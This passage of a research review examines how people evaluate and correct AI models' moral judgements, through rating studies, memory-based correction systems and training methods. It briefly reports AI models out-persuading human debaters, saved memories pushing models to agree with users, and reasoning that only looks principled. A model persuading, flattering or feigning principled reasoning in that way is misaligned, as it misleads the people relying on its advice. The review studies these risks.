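Aharoni and colleagues took care to make the comparison fair to the students. They collected answers from 68 undergraduates and used the best ones, but took GPT-4's first answer each time. They also corrected the grammar in both sets. Only seven participants guessed that a machine had written any of the passages. But the researchers controlled length only loosely, limiting GPT-4 to 600 characters, and its passages averaged 405 characters against the students' 324. When they later revealed that each pair contained a machine's answer, 80% of participants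 identified it in more than half of the pairs. When asked how they could tell, 70% mentioned word choice and 70% mentioned length. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a published reply, attributes the higher ratings to style.

The passages about the robbery show why style is hard to separate from moral content. The student wrote that the robber hurt an innocent man and meant to do wrong from the beginning. GPT-4's answer referred to the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy" and added that spending the money on drugs would perpetuate a cycle of addiction. GPT-4's answer gives more reasons, but the one about drugs adds little, because robbing someone at gunpoint to pay for groceries would be wrong too. A participant could rate GPT-4's passage as more intelligent without noticing this.

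Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder, 900 people rated GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's. Ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. In another study by the same team, people also rated a GPT model's explanations above those of ordinary participants. The differences were small. Readers' ratings can't establish that AI can match or surpass human moral reasoning, although The Decoder concludes that it can. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that such studies need to be treated with skepticism because the column's questions are so difficult.

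Another comparison with Appiah, *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, controlled for style by giving GPT-4 an example of his writing to imitate. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the researchers used 20 questions from the column and three groups of readers: 18 ethics experts (13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi), 69 business students and 100 people from an online panel. All three groups rated the advice highly, and those who saw both versions couldn't tell which was GPT-4's. This makes it less likely that style alone explains GPT-4's good ratings. But the experts may have found the two sets of reasons equally good either because the reasons were equally good or because the experts missed the flaws in one set.

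A high rating shows that an explanation is plausible to the people who rated it, but not that the advice is consistent, and models do worse on consistency. PsyPost describes experiments in which models favoured inaction over action more strongly than people do. The models also leaned towards one of the two answers to yes–no questions, which people didn't, so the wording of a question could affect the advice. One of the researchers, Maier, warned that good ratings from people don't mean such advice is sound. The ratings may also partly reflect training for approval, since Kasat and colleagues found that models trained this way use a much richer moral vocabulary than models tuned for programming.

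### Whether explanations help people catch errors

An explanation could still help a critic if it made mistakes easier to see, but early experiments on simpler tasks were discouraging. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer questions from a law-school admission test, with recommendations from an AI system about as accurate as they were. When the system also gave explanations, people accepted more of its recommendations, right or wrong, and the accuracy of their final answers did not improve.

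Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. Their participants solved mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. When the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easy to check, participants accepted fewer of the AI's errors. A moral explanation makes an answer only partly easier to check. "He could have phoned" directs the critic to a fact she can look up, but gives her no quick way to check whether that fact outweighs a dying mother.

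Experiments on moral advice suggest that people may not use the reasons much. For *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked Americans in May 2023 whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a trolley that would otherwise kill five people. Participants first read advice for or against pushing him, which ChatGPT had produced in 2022. Some saw the advice with an argument, and others saw only the advice. The researchers attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed moral advisor. The table gives the share of the 1,269 participants who judged that pushing the stranger was right.

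| Source and form of the advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, without an argument | 78% | 19% |

The direction of the advice made a difference of 43 to 59 percentage points, but including an argument made no reliable difference. Those who followed ChatGPT's advice did find it more plausible with an argument, rating it 4.31 out of 6, compared with 3.49 without one. Krügel and colleagues suggest that dilemmas are so uncomfortable that people welcome any way out and find their reasons afterwards.

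The bridge is an extreme case, and the advice was a fixed text. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used more ordinary problems. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns it would sell for $300 online. In the third study, 663 people first marked their view on a 100-point scale, then tried out a chatbot and read its advice to take the higher price. One group got reasonable arguments, such as what the extra $100 could pay for. A second group got the recommendation followed by a neutral summary of the problem. A third got absurd arguments, including one about fortune-telling squirrels.

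The bare recommendation moved people about seven points towards selling online, and the reasonable arguments moved them no further. The absurd arguments moved them about seven points the other way, which Landes and colleagues had not predicted. They conclude that people follow a recommendation if nothing in it looks obviously wrong.

Another possible explanation is that people who read the neutral summary were responding to a reason rather than deferring to the chatbot. The summary mentioned that the laptop would fetch $300, which is the main reason to sell it online, so they could have thought of the argument themselves. The study also leaves out reasons that sound sensible but are wrong, which are the ones a critic most needs to catch. A prediction from a squirrel is easy to recognize as a bad reason, but it is harder to notice that one of the study's "good" reasons, that the uncle would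 probably understand, is only a guess about him.

### How far advice can move a reviewer

A critic who distrusts a system because of its poor record may still be swayed by its advice when that advice looks sensible. In their second study, Landes and colleagues gave 490 people either a useful chatbot or one that answered everyday questions with nonsense, such as suggesting interpretive dance and potted plants when asked about colleagues who didn't do their share of a group project. People rated the second chatbot as far less trustworthy, but its later moral advice, which looked sensible, changed their answers about as much as the useful chatbot's did.

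A system that tries to persuade could have a larger effect. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared recent models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a statement about British policy before and after exchanging messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could earn bonuses, but the AI systems still moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did.

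The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Even after this practice, the AI kept a lead of 4.1 points. The lead disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write messages as short as the debaters' and wait as long before sending them. Without those limits, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

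These systems were told to persuade people about policy, whereas a model that explains a moral verdict may not be. Still, the experiments suggest that the amount of material matters. A critic who receives six claims in every reply can't check them all before the next reply arrives. The association could limit explanations to a few sentences, but this would only remove the AI's advantage over people, since the AI with short, slow messages was still as persuasive as a coached debater. Choosing critics who know the subject might also help, because the AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue.

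### Ways to protect the critic's judgement

One precaution is for the critic to write down her own verdict before she reads the model's. The participants in the second and third studies by Landes and colleagues did this and still changed their answers. But everyone in those studies answered first, and they might have changed their answers more if they hadn't. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) used a task about healthy meals to test several ways of making people think before they relied on an AI, including having them decide before they saw its suggestion. Taken together, these methods led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions than ordinary explanations did, though people liked the most effective methods least. A critic of moral verdicts could also write down her grounds. She would then notice a mismatch like the one at the toll booth, and if she changed her mind,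 she could ask which reason had changed it.

She could also ask for the strongest reason against the verdict. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested a version of this with questions about stories that the human judges couldn't read. Two models with access to the stories argued for different answers, and the judges chose the right one 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help. The models could quote the story to support their claims, and each question had a known answer, whereas a moral dispute often has no such text or known answer. Models can also argue for almost any side. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* reports that an early ChatGPT argued sometimes for and sometimes against sacrificing one life to save five, depending on how the question was worded. The critic should therefore treat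 an opposing reason as a possibility to investigate. If the model suggests that the man who forgot the dog may have had an emergency, she can ask him.

The remaining option is a second model that looks for faults in the first one's explanation. Saunders and colleagues (2022) found in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that model-written criticisms helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. Moral explanations may be harder to criticise this way, because leading models have many of the same habits. In Machidon and colleagues' study, two leading models overlapped more in the principles they chose for everyday wrongdoing than two people did, and every model misplaced the objection to the driver's excuse, so a second model would probably have approved of the first one's reason. A second model may also be swayed by the first one's explanation,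 like the reviewing model in the British simulation that missed more violations when it saw the other model's reasoning. The critic could instead have the second model judge the complaint before it sees the first one's explanation, and then compare both models' reasons with her own.

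## Giving corrections that the model rereads

Suppose the man who never came to feed his neighbour's dog had spent that evening with his dying mother. The housing association's critic rejects the model's reason, that he could have phoned, and replies, "Someone at a dying parent's bedside has a good excuse for breaking a small promise." The comment doesn't change the model's parameters, and the next complaint arrives in a new conversation, so the comment will have no effect on it.

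The simplest way to correct a model with feedback is to save the comment and show it to the model again when a similar case comes up. This requires no further training, and the comment stays in plain language, so people can read, reword or delete it. The hard part is finding the right comment for a new case, because two cases can raise the same moral problem without sharing any words.

### Correcting what the question is about

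Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2022), in *MemPrompt*, paired GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, with a growing store of corrections. GPT-3 answers each question and also states what the question is about, which gives the user a second thing to correct. One of their examples is a blender:

1. The user enters "Turning my blender on at 3AM".
2. GPT-3 answers that it's bad and states that the question is about authority. Worked examples in the prompt show it how to produce both parts.
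3. The user replies, "No, it is about harm."
4. The program saves the situation together with this comment.
5. When someone enters a new situation, such as drilling at midnight, the program looks for a similar one in the store. If the match is close enough, it attaches the saved comment to the new situation.
6. GPT-3 answers again, now with "it is about harm" in its input.

The user can make this correction without knowing the answer. Someone who isn't sure whether it is wrong to run a blender at 3 a.m. can still see that the question concerns the neighbours' sleep much more than authority. Madaan and colleagues point out that a user who already knew the answer would not need to ask.

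They tested the system on two tasks with cases from Delphi's dataset. In one, the correction was one of ten categories, such as loyalty, fairness or harm. In the other, it was a short moral principle, and the cases were among the longest 1% in the dataset. A program simulated the user by supplying the dataset's category or principle for a case whenever GPT-3 answered it wrongly.

| Form of the correction | Accuracy without saved corrections | Accuracy with them |
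|---|---|---|
| Category | 48.3% | 60.0% |
| Principle in words | 34.4% | 45.2% |

Some of the remaining errors were trivial. For example, GPT-3 labeled teaching your child a musical instrument "good", while the dataset's label was "okay".

The simulated user commented only on wrong answers, so it had to know the right ones. The experiments therefore don't test whether a user can correct the model's reading of a case without knowing the verdict, which is the method's most attractive feature. The simulated user would also have made no comment on a case like the blender if the dataset labeled running it as bad, because only the model's reason was wrong.

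More accurate readings didn't reliably lead to more accurate verdicts either. In the task with categories, the correlation between the two kinds of accuracy was only 0.36, where 1 would be a perfect match. The worked examples show GPT-3 a comment followed by a reading that repeats it, so GPT-3 can get the reading right by copying a word like "harm" without judging how bad the harm is.

Finding the right comment was also difficult. Filling in a false time sheet and telling your parents you are studying when you are at a party are both lies to an authority, but the two descriptions look nothing alike. Madaan and colleagues added a second model that reads a new case and predicts what comment would apply to it. The program then looks for the saved comment closest to that prediction. In the task with principles, accuracy was 45.2%, compared with 38.5% for a search that compared sentences directly.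 But the second model has to roughly identify the moral issue in a case before the program can find the correction.

### Looking up similar judgements

*Revision Transformers* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that stores statements or earlier judgements and places the closest one before a new question. To find it, a language model converts the question and every stored entry into lists of numbers. The program then calculates the similarity between the question q and each entry r:

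sim(q, r) = (e_q · e_r) / (‖e_q‖ ‖e_r‖)

Here e_q and e_r are the two lists, the dot multiplies them number by number and adds the results, and the bars give a list's length as a vector. The similarity is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and lower when they diverge. In the main experiments, the program ignored every entry that scored 0.875 or less and used only the closest of the rest. If no entry passed the threshold, the program displayed a message that it had found nothing relevant, so that the user could add an entry.

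One stored sentence was "Aircrafts pollute the environment." Without it, the model answered that aircraft are good for the environment. The sentence scored 0.90 against the question of whether aircraft are bad for the environment, and the model answered yes when given it. It scored only 0.69 against a question about the fastest way to travel to New York. When Friedrich and colleagues supplied it anyway, the model still recommended flying, which was correct because the question was only about speed.

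A high threshold keeps out irrelevant entries but leaves more questions with no entry. As Friedrich and colleagues raised the threshold, accuracy fell towards that of the model on its own.

They tested the system on the part of Delphi's dataset in which a model accepts or rejects moral statements. They used T0 as the underlying model and left its parameters unchanged.

| Stored entries | Agreement with the dataset's judgements |
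|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| 398,468 | 86% |
| 29,825 | 86% |
| 32,912 | 91% |

The largest store held all the training data. For the smallest, Friedrich and colleagues kept only the entries that had helped the model judge a separate set of cases correctly. This left about 5,000 of the 40,000 test questions without a close match. Adding 3,087 entries gave about 3,000 of those questions a match and raised agreement by five percentage points, whereas the 368,643 discarded entries made no difference to the rounded score. Asking a user for help when nothing matches therefore looks like a good use of their time.

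However, the users in this experiment were also simulated. The stored entries and test questions came from the same dataset, so they probably resembled each other more than a real person's comments would resemble the next complaint. Success was measured by agreement with Delphi's annotators, so a store that accurately recorded the values of someone who disagreed with them would have scored worse. Both studies also used models now several generations old. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens, and the ethics prompts nearly reached that limit. Current models can reread far more text with each case, so the search matters less, but the model still has to work out which comments apply.

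In the main tests, Friedrich and colleagues' entries were cases with verdicts but no reasons. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) discusses a broader plan to guide models with a collection of cases, much as lawyers argue from precedent. The plan's advantage is that people can often agree about a particular case when they can't agree on a principle. But a verdict without reasons, like a label, doesn't specify which feature of the case mattered, so the model has to infer it.

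### Live users and newer systems

A few real people have corrected a system of this kind, though on science questions. *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark, 2022) describes TeachMe, which supports each answer with a short chain of statements that the model rates as true. It picks the answer with the highest-scoring chain, so a user who disagrees can look for the faulty statement.

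In one exchange, TeachMe answered that a magnet can pick up a penny because pennies are made of magnetic metal. The user added that a penny is made of copper. TeachMe then gave the same answer, now on the premise that magnets attract copper. The user marked this premise as false, and the answer changed. TeachMe saved both corrections, and the second one later led it to answer correctly about a copper pan.

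Eight colleagues of the researchers each corrected TeachMe on five questions, which took 19 minutes on average. Its score on 26 other questions then rose from 38% to 55%. The researchers had chosen questions that were difficult for TeachMe, and the test questions drew on the same five scientific facts as the questions used for the corrections. Of 208 test answers, 41 changed from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong. In about a fifth of the improvements, TeachMe reached the right answer through a bad argument.

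Unlike a fact about magnets, the critic's comment about dying parents is open to dispute, and another critic may save the opposite.

People try to correct models on moral matters. *User-Driven Value Alignment* (2024) examines how users of AI companions, which are chatbots designed to act as friends or partners, respond to the chatbots' biased and discriminatory remarks. Some users avoided technical fixes, such as changing the settings, because these would have spoiled the experience. The people who notice problems might therefore not use a correction system that requires them to leave the conversation and edit a list.

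Newer systems write the notes themselves. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026), an agent built on GPT-4.1 can ask a question before it acts and receive a correction afterwards. A language model condenses what the user says into a short note, which the agent retrieves for later tasks. The agent keeps each user's notes separate, so one person's corrections can't contradict another's. But the work concerns personal preferences, and other language models simulated the users. Programmers also keep standing instructions for coding agents in files such as CLAUDE.md. *MemoSync* (2026) asked 12 programmers about this and other practices.

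Consumer chatbots also save notes, mostly without being asked. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined 2,050 entries from real users' ChatGPT memories and found that only 84 (4%) came from an explicit instruction to remember or forget something. The researchers searched for trigger words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed requests worded differently. Still, a user who checks which moral corrections a chatbot has kept may find mostly notes they didn't ask it to save.

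### Telling the model to think again

A general instruction avoids the search, because the same text can go in front of every case. Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic popularised this approach in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023). They took questions that invited stereotyped answers, added instructions to avoid bias, and reported that models with at least 22 billion parameters could follow them.

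Later researchers looked at what such instructions do inside a model. *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that prompts of this kind shift the model's activations in directions that people can interpret. Adding the same shifts directly, a form of steering, changed the model's behaviour more than the prompts did. However, *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can recognise that their output is immoral but struggle to identify the cause, and that the correction relies on shortcuts in how the text is phrased.

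*ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of prompting four models for moral judgements. The table shows three: a plain question, a question preceded by five worked examples, and a multi-stage procedure in which the model corrects itself. The short cases come from the ETHICS collection, and the long ones from Scruples, a collection of disputes from an online forum. Each long case has five possible answers about who is at fault.

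| Model and cases | Plain question | Five examples | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, short | 94.6% | 95.2% | 89.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, short | 93.7% | 93.9% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, short | 92.6% | 91.2% | 78.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, short | 87.7% | 91.9% | 73.6% |
| GPT-4.1, long | 50.3% | 53.5% | 49.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, long | 54.6% | 57.1% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, long | 34.8% | 47.3% | 40.5% |
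| DeepSeek-V3.1, long | 49.3% | 58.7% | 44.0% |

Self-correction lowered agreement with the dataset in seven of the eight comparisons, and on the short cases it used 17 to 30 times as many tokens as the plain question. Thomas and colleagues also made small edits to short cases to see whether the verdict changed when it should. In one pair, a person puts shampoo in someone's coffee in the original and sugar in the edited version, and the self-correction procedure misjudged the sugar version.

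The size of the drop is uncertain. To save money, Thomas and colleagues ran self-correction on only 50 to 100 of the short cases per model, compared with at least 850 for the cheaper methods. When they compared methods on the same cases, self-correction still did reliably worse than two of the best. They tested only one generic version of self-correction. They also used a program to extract the verdicts from the text, which is more error-prone when the text is long.

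When a model gets about 94% of cases right, a second look can fix few answers and could turn many correct ones wrong. "Think again" doesn't indicate whether the first answer was wrong, whereas the critic's comment about the dying mother raises a consideration the model had missed. The five examples did better than the plain question in seven of the eight comparisons, although they came from the same collections as the test cases, which may have helped.

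### How a saved correction goes wrong

Suppose the association saves the critic's comment along with the complaint about the dog. The next complaint is about a man who promised to feed a neighbour's dog and went to a party instead. Nearly every word matches the saved complaint, so the search may return the comment about dying parents. If the model applies it, the critic will see a strangely lenient verdict, which may refer to a bereavement that isn't in the complaint.

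MemPrompt sometimes retrieved a saved comment that didn't fit the case. Someone wrote that he had looked up a former girlfriend on Instagram and felt great because she wasn't as pretty as she used to be. The program retrieved a comment about looking at someone's social media, and GPT-3 answered that his behavior was good. The dataset treats the case as one of judging people by their looks and labels it bad. Madaan and colleagues examined a sample of GPT-3's misreadings and found that about a third involved a poorly chosen comment. In TeachMe, one user's remark that animals can navigate by magnetic patterns helped the system with a question about birds but changed its answer to a question about gills from salmon to penguins. *PairPref* (2026) points out that a saved preference can be on the right topic and still be the wrong one to use.

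The search can also miss a comment that does apply. If a woman fails to let in a neighbour's plumber because her child is in hospital, the complaint mentions neither a dog nor a parent. The critic then sees the model repeat a mistake she thought she had corrected. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues found that this was the most common problem in TeachMe. In 27 of the 50 failures they examined, the necessary fact was in the store but the search didn't return it.

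A critic who sees the old mistake again may decide that her comment was too narrow and replace it with "Family emergencies excuse broken promises." The search now finds the new comment for the woman with the plumber, but also for a tenant who has not paid his rent for a year and says that his brother is ill. The model gives correct verdicts on cases like the one the critic had in mind and bad ones on cases she never considered. The search works properly in both, but the new rule is too broad.

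Newer models may make this worse by applying saved text too widely. *BenchPreS* (2026) tested whether models use a saved preference where it is appropriate and leave it out where it isn't. Models that used preferences more often where they were appropriate also tended to use them more often where they weren't. Reasoning and explicit instructions to be selective changed the results but didn't solve the problem. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) gives examples, such as a hotel recommendation that mentions the user's earlier interest in cosmetic surgery.

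A model that writes its own notes can also turn a narrow remark into a broad rule. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), five models wrote notes after an ordinary chat, such as one about a dinner menu, that contained one passing remark. Between 78% and 100% of the notes recorded the remark as a lasting trait of the user, involving anxiety, numbers or forms. Only one model, DeepSeek, showed a clear increase in later answers that left out important information, compared with the same chat without the remark. A model could similarly record "he had a good excuse this time" as "the critic is lenient about promises". Saved memories can also encourage a model to agree with its user, and *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tests this with simulated users who start with a mistaken moral view.

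Saved comments can also contradict each other. Suppose a second critic saves the comment "A promise to look after an animal comes first, because the animal can't look after itself." A system that retrieves a single entry will use whichever is closer to the wording of the new complaint. The man is then to blame if the neighbour writes mostly about the hungry dog, but not if she writes mostly about his mother. The critics would see opposite verdicts on what they regard as the same case. Dargasz's agent might have derived no obligation at all from contradictory corrections, which is at least easier to notice. Friedrich and colleagues raise a related worry that someone could reverse the meaning of an entry without making it less relevant to the question. A similarity threshold would then let the reversed entry through.

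Giving the model both comments doesn't guarantee a sensible result. *STALE* (2026) examined 400 scenarios in which new information makes an old memory invalid. Models that recognised the memory as outdated did not always act on the update, and they were easily misled by questions that assumed the old information was still true. *Not All Memories Are Equal* (2026) proposes using a small language model to label pairs of entries as compatible, neutral or contradictory and decide whether to keep or revise them. This suits facts that go out of date, such as a team's procedures, but the two critics disagree about what matters more, and a newer comment doesn't make the older one false.

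The association could tell most of these faults apart if the program displayed the retrieved comment beside each verdict. A blank space would mean the search had found nothing, and a comment about the wrong issue would mean it had found a superficial match. If the right comment appeared but the verdict looked wrong, the critic could delete the comment and rerun the complaint, as she did with the accent, to see whether the comment had affected the verdict.

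## Training corrections into the model

A saved comment works only if the program finds it for each new case, and the developer pays for the model to reread it every time. The alternative is to change the model's parameters so that the correction works without anyone supplying it again.

Training a correction into the model makes most sense when the correction should hold in every case. The housing association's model should never count a man's accent against him, but a search may not retrieve that reminder for every complaint that needs it. Some corrections are also needed in more places than any prompt could cover.

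However, once a correction is trained into the model, the critic can no longer find it as a sentence, because training spreads its effect over millions or billions of numbers, none of which is labelled with her remark. If she regrets the correction, the developer can restore an earlier copy of the model, but that usually discards every later correction too. She is still working out when her comment about dying parents applies, so it is probably better left in the store for a while.

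### Marking what the model should ignore

The oldest of these methods doesn't require natural language. *Better interaction with artificial intelligence* (2023) gives the example of a network trained to recognise polar bears from photographs that all have snow in the background. The network learns to detect the snow, so it labels a brown bear in snow as a polar bear. Its answers on the training photographs are all correct, so a person who could only change labels would find no errors to correct.

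In explanatory interactive learning, a person corrects the model's explanation of its answer. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) divides the process into four steps. With an image classifier that relies on snow, for example, the program selects a photograph, the model gives its answer with a map of the pixels that influenced it, the person marks the snow as irrelevant, and further training makes the model rely on the snow less.

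Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, provided a widely used way to do the last step. Training a network means adjusting its parameters to reduce a number called the loss. For one photograph, their loss is

L = −log p(y) + λ Σ_d [ A_d × ∂/∂x_d Σ_k log p(k) ]²

The first part is the usual penalty for wrong answers, where p(y) is the probability the model gives to the correct label y. The second part is the penalty for wrong reasons. Here x_d is the brightness of pixel d, and A_d is 1 if the person marked that pixel as irrelevant and 0 if not. The derivative measures how much the model's log probabilities, added up over all the possible labels k, would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. If it is 3 for a marked pixel, the pixel adds 9λ to the loss, and an unmarked pixel adds nothing. The constant λ sets how much reasons count compared with answers.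 (Ross and colleagues also add a standard term that keeps the parameters small.)

Friedrich and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits with a small square in the corner that indicated the correct digit in the training images but not in the test images. The ordinary network classified 78.9% of the test images correctly, and the network trained with the penalty classified 98.8% correctly, the same as a network trained on images without the squares. A few dozen marked images were enough. On photographs of skin lesions, some of which contained coloured patches, none of the six methods they compared improved accuracy, although the explanations depended less on the patches.

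The penalty acts on one kind of explanation, so a good result under that kind may not hold under others. The digit network's reliance on the square fell from 23.1% to zero when measured with the explanation method used in training, but only from 59.8% to 32.1% when measured with LIME, a different method that alters parts of the image and records how the answer changes. *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL* (2023) therefore proposes correcting a model through several explanation methods at once. A network that can no longer use the snow may also start relying on the grey sky, because the marks don't show which features define a polar bear.

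Marking suits pictures because the snow occupies particular pixels and is irrelevant wherever it appears. It would also work for a few moral corrections. For example, the critic could mark every mention of an accent in the complaints. But most moral criticism is about what a fact means, and the critic can use a mark only to show that a fact should make no difference.

Ross and colleagues cite a model that predicted the risk to pneumonia patients. It learned that asthma lowered the risk, because patients with asthma had received better care. If a doctor marked asthma as irrelevant, the model would stop treating it as protective but would still be wrong, since asthma raises the risk. Likewise, the dying mother is highly relevant to the broken promise. The critic wants her to count in the man's favour, and only when the promise is small, but marking words can't express that principle.

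*Talking Back* (Dix, Turchi and colleagues, 2025) proposes, but does not test, richer kinds of explanation that people could give a system, such as a weight for each feature, or an intermediate concept like "irregular heart rhythm" that the raw data doesn't contain. Free text can express the most because it can introduce new concepts and rules, but it is difficult to use in training because a program first has to identify those rules in the text. Language models now do much of this.

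### Turning comments into better answers

A language model can translate a comment by rewriting its own answer. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, used summaries of posts from the online forum Reddit:

1. A model writes a summary, and a person comments on what is wrong with it.
2. The model reads the post, its summary and the comment, and writes 20 revised summaries.
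3. A program scores how similar each revision is to the comment and picks the closest one.
4. The researchers fine-tune a model on the chosen revisions, without the comments, so that it learns to write summaries like these from the start.

The method depends on the second step, so Scheurer and colleagues first checked whether models could follow a comment. They gave the models sentences with up to ten offensive words and asked them to remove up to three specific ones. The largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time. The next largest did so 8.7% of the time, and the two smallest about 1%. This has since become less of an obstacle. Two years later, other researchers had a model with 7 billion parameters revise its own answers in response to comments.

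With only 100 comments, the fine-tuned GPT-3 wrote summaries that judges preferred to the post authors' own 51% of the time, counting ties as half. A model fine-tuned on the uncorrected summaries reached 44%. The test used 100 posts, and each figure had a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. But the revisions did respond to the comments. At least one point from the comment was taken up in 72% of them, compared with 15% when the model revised its summary without seeing the comment.

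The third step would need care with moral comments. Scheurer and colleagues chose the revision closest to the comment because a comment on a summary often describes what a better summary would contain. If a critic writes that someone at a dying parent's bedside has a good excuse for breaking a promise, the closest revision may be one that repeats that phrase, even if it doesn't weigh the excuse against the importance of the promise. The fine-tuning data also don't show where the excuse stops applying.

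### How one comment spreads

*RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) studies how a correction can spread to situations it wasn't meant for. It gives this example of feedback: "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." A model that learns this too broadly also drops emojis from messages to friends. Training only on emails to the boss can cause this, because nothing in the data penalises changes elsewhere.

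The researchers' method, C3PO, turns a single comment into training data that include questions where the comment applies and questions where it doesn't. One comment asks for only code in reply to specific programming questions about Python. GPT-4 writes questions to which this applies, such as a request for a basic queue in Python, and similar questions to which it doesn't, such as whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing. The researchers add unrelated questions from an existing collection, such as when the Haitian revolution began. The model being corrected answers all the questions, then revises its answers to those where the comment applies.

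The training objective has a part for each group:

L = L_pref(applies) + λ₁ L_keep(unrelated) + λ₂ L_keep(near misses)

L_keep is the negative log probability of the model's original answer, so it rises if training makes that answer less likely. L_pref compares the revised answer y⁺ with the original y⁻:

L_pref = −log σ( log [π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − log [π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)] )

Here π is the probability of an answer under the model in training, π₀ is its probability under the original model, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Before training, both ratios are 1, so the loss is −log ½, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the revised answer and halves that of the original answer, the loss falls to −log 0.8, or 0.22. This formula, called direct preference optimisation, is a common way to train on pairs of answers.

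Stephan and colleagues tested 100 comments on Mistral-7B, half written by people and half by GPT-4. The first column of scores shows how much better the model followed the comment where it applied, and the second shows how much its behaviour changed where it shouldn't have. The overall score is the average of the first score and one minus the second.

| Method | Followed where it applies | Changed elsewhere | Overall |
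|---|---|---|---|
| Comment in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Comment in the prompt, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Fine-tuning on revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Fine-tuning on revised answers, plus original answers elsewhere | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| Preference training alone | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.71 |

C3PO cut the unwanted changes by more than two thirds compared with putting the comment in the prompt, but the model also followed the comment somewhat less. With a stricter version, designed to preserve the probability of every possible next word on the other questions, the model followed the comment much less. Developers therefore have to balance following the comment against avoiding unwanted changes.

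GPT-4 helped determine where each comment applies and also scored most of the answers, which favours a method that learns to match GPT-4's judgements about where comments apply. Most people would agree on where comments about emojis and code apply. For the critic's comment, GPT-4 would have to decide whether it covers a dying friend as well as a parent, and whether a month's rent counts as a small promise. These are moral decisions that the critic never made, but they would be recorded in a list of example complaints, sorted by whether her comment applies. She could read the list before training and move any examples she thinks are misplaced.

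### Training on written principles

A company that wants to change how a model behaves in general can write down principles and have a model apply them to thousands of answers. *Constitutional AI* (2022), by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a two-stage method for doing this, named after its list of principles, or constitution.

In the first stage, a model trained to be helpful answers requests designed to provoke harmful replies. A program prompts it to criticise its answer using a randomly chosen principle and then rewrite the answer. After several rounds, the researchers fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. The method resembles learning from comments, except that the model writes the comments.

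In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each request, and a language model picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices train a preference model, which then scores answers during reinforcement learning. People still judged which answers were helpful, but the judgements about harm came from the model applying the principles.

Suppose the principle is that a judgement should consider a person's circumstances, and the model has condemned the man for not phoning. The first stage might produce the criticism that the verdict ignores his mother, and then a kinder verdict. The second stage would reward the kinder verdict over the harsher one. But the fine-tuning examples leave out the criticism, and a choice between two answers, like a label, doesn't include the reason for it. The model has to infer the principle from many such cases.

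Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI researchers described in December 2024, teaches a model the text of its rules more directly. A reasoning model is given a request and the relevant part of a written safety specification, and writes a chain of thought that applies it. Another model, also given the specification, filters out poor examples. The researchers then remove the specification from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the rules and reason from them without being shown them. They then use reinforcement learning with a judge that is given the specification and the final answer but not the chain of thought, to avoid rewarding reasoning that merely looks principled.

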